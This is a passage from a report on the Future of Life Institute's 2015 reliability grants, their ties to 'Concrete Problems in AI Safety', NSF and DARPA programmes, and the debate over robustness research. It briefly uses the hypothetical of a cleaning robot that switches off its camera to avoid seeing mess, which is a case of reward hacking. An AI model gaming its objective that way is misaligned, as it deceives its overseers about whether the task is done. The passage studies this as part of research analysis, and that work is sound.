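| Distributional shift | Use office methods on a factory floor | Dietterich, Li, Liang, Ziebart |

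"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has some documented links with the programme. FLI grant 2015–143898 supported Paul Christiano, one of its six authors, so this report counts the paper as an output of the programme. It does not count as an output of a reliability grant, because Christiano's project was about human oversight. Of his co-authors, Dario Amodei had sat on FLI's review panel, and Jacob Steinhardt had written one of the papers from Liang's grant. The six also thank Dewey for helpful discussions.

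It is less clear that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" needed the programme. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and the paper thanks the team there for encouraging publication. It also says that earlier informal writings by two of the six inspired parts of it. Open Philanthropy thought the grant round might have deepened Amodei's interest in safety, but was not confident of it. FLI's support for part of Christiano's time on the paper is therefore documented, but its influence on the ideas is only plausible.

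Amodei and colleagues discussed Ziebart's and Liang's subject at length and criticised part of it. Methods for covariate shift assume that the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Nobody can test this without labelled data from the new conditions, so a system that depends on it may fail silently. Ziebart's worst-case classifier makes the same assumption. Amodei and colleagues were more hopeful about "partially specified" models, which assume only a few facts about the data, though they doubted whether such models would work in complicated settings. Their examples include estimating a model's error from unlabelled data using independence assumptions, as Steinhardt and Liang did.

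They also describe machine learning "with contracts", an idea borrowed from software engineering. Most learning systems come with an implicit contract that they will work well if the data they receive in use come from the same source as the training data. This condition is hard to check and rarely true, so engineers would do better with weaker conditions that they can reason about. In the verification theorem from FLI's research priorities, using a weaker condition means choosing a φ that is more likely to hold.

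Amodei and colleagues give formal proof much less space in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They call the work on aircraft collision avoidance an "impressive and successful effort" but place it among related efforts by another community. They add that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification was often not feasible. Aiken, Ermon, Kumar and Platzer therefore worked largely outside the paper's taxonomy, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later described as commonly cited. Rubinstein's subject, security, appears in the paper only as a related problem.

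### NSF and DARPA

FLI had hoped to fund work that the government would not. Open Philanthropy reported that the programme may have influenced government funders. In its review, it wrote that Russell had argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call. Open Philanthropy believed that Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, but it was not sure whether the grant round had played any part.

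NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited researchers to send proposals on certain subjects to an existing programme called Robust Intelligence. NSF published it on 28 August 2015, four days before FLI's grants began. The letter names Munoz-Avila as a contact but mentions neither Russell nor FLI, and it attributes the invitation to growing interest among the programme's own researchers. Its subjects overlap considerably with those in FLI's call. FLI had asked how to keep human control over a system "after it begins to operate", and NSF asked "how to ensure system behavior after deployment". NSF also wanted systems that measure their own uncertainty, diagnose their own faults and recognise their limits.

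A funder that knew Russell says he pressed for this wording, and the similar language makes that plausible. The January open letter came early enough that it could have influenced NSF's letter, but the awards, announced only eight weeks before NSF's letter, probably came too late.

The letter brought no new money. NSF called it "neither a special competition nor a new program", and proposals had to compete with all others for the same budget. Researchers learned from it that NSF welcomed such work. This is a problem for FLI's rule about complementing ordinary funders, because Dietterich's, Li's and Liang's subjects now fitted an NSF programme almost exactly. FLI could not have known this when it chose the three researchers, but by the day their grants started they could have applied to NSF for similar work.

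NSF later launched two programmes whose descriptions would have suited Dietterich's 2015 proposal. In 2016 it launched *Smart and Autonomous Systems* to fund work on machines that can recognise their own limits, such as a car that can detect when conditions are unsuitable for self-driving. In 2023 it launched *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* to fund work on systems that withstand extreme events and on ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. The likeness is weak evidence of FLI's influence, since cars and other products that relied on machine learning were giving every funder reason to care about these problems. Open Philanthropy is more directly connected to the 2023 programme, which it helped to fund.

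The link to DARPA is weaker still. Open Philanthropy believed that DARPA's programme on explainable AI, which funded systems that give reasons for their decisions, might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's round, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. The dates are consistent with one. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, say that the agency formulated the programme in 2015, began the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021. But Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give a military reason for the programme, which is that intelligence analysts and the operators of autonomous vehicles need to know when to trust a machine's recommendation.

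Explanation was also a minor theme in FLI's round, addressed by Veloso's project and part of Dietterich's. Oregon State University, where Dietterich and Li both worked, later led one of DARPA's eleven development teams. This shows that the two funders supported some of the same people, but not that one funder caused the other's programme.

The clearest case of new money following an FLI grant is Liang's. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded Stanford $1,337,600 for his safety research, more than five times what FLI had given him.

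### Was reliability the useful part?

Researchers disagree about whether work of this kind deserved safety funding at all, though they disagree more about reliability research in general than about these nine grants.

Sceptics regard robustness research as ordinary machine learning. Companies that sell self-driving cars or medical software need their products to work, so they have their own reasons to pay for it. Staff from Boeing and Microsoft helped Dietterich organise a 2015 symposium on machine learning that discussed "unknown unknowns". Amodei and colleagues give this view some support by noting that distributional shift and safe exploration already had a sizable literature, while reward hacking and side effects had less. A funder with a few million dollars might have done more good on the neglected subjects.

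Progress on reliability can also be hard to separate from general progress in AI. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with models' general ability. On those benchmarks, simply building a larger model will appear to improve safety. Larger networks trained on more images also did much better on the corruption benchmark that Hendrycks had built with Dietterich.

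The sceptics' strongest argument is that a reliable system can consistently do the wrong thing. Suppose the cleaning robot has learned to switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. Making it robust to changes in lighting, floor plan and furniture would only ensure that it does this in every building. Of the nine project summaries, only Liang's mentioned the question of whether a system understands the values behind its task, and the papers tied to his grant do not address it.

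Amodei and colleagues defend practical work on different grounds. They argue that people can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligent machines, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. They think studying failures in real systems will probably help against many kinds of risk, near and distant. Researchers can also run experiments on such failures and find out if they are wrong. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had likewise named robustness to changes in context and well-calibrated uncertainty among the directions it found most promising, though with low confidence.

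The programme's results partly support this side. Other researchers could reuse the corruption benchmark, and the bounds on attacks led to a series of improved methods. Kumar's project dealt most directly with machines smarter than people, and its robot was still unbuilt at the end of the published account. But one unfinished project with a $36,750 grant is a poor test of long-term research.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* criticises the practical approach from another direction. It matches three of the five problems with real cases and looks for aspects that existing frameworks address inadequately. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the technical design process something went wrong, which can easily leave out the managers who deploy a system and the people who have to work with it. Most of the nine reliability projects have the same limitation, since they looked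 for the remedy in the algorithm or the proof.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the worst failures of advanced AI will resemble today's errors on a larger scale. Better uncertainty estimates and monitors will help with failures of that kind, but if the main danger is a capable system pursuing the wrong goal, they will help only where they reveal that something unusual is happening.

FLI said in 2015 that later competitions would probably focus on the areas that proved most successful. For its second round, in 2018, it asked for research on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most mental tasks, and gave about $2 million to ten projects. Ermon was the only one of the nine reliability project leaders to win again. His new project was about inferring values from the behaviour of several agents and did not involve certificates of accuracy. Another of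 the ten, led by Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford, was about verifying systems in which people and machines act together. The change of theme may mean FLI had come to think reliability less important. It may equally mean that FLI expected NSF, companies and Open Philanthropy to pay for it. If so, the second round followed the first round's rule about complementing other funders more closely than the first round did.
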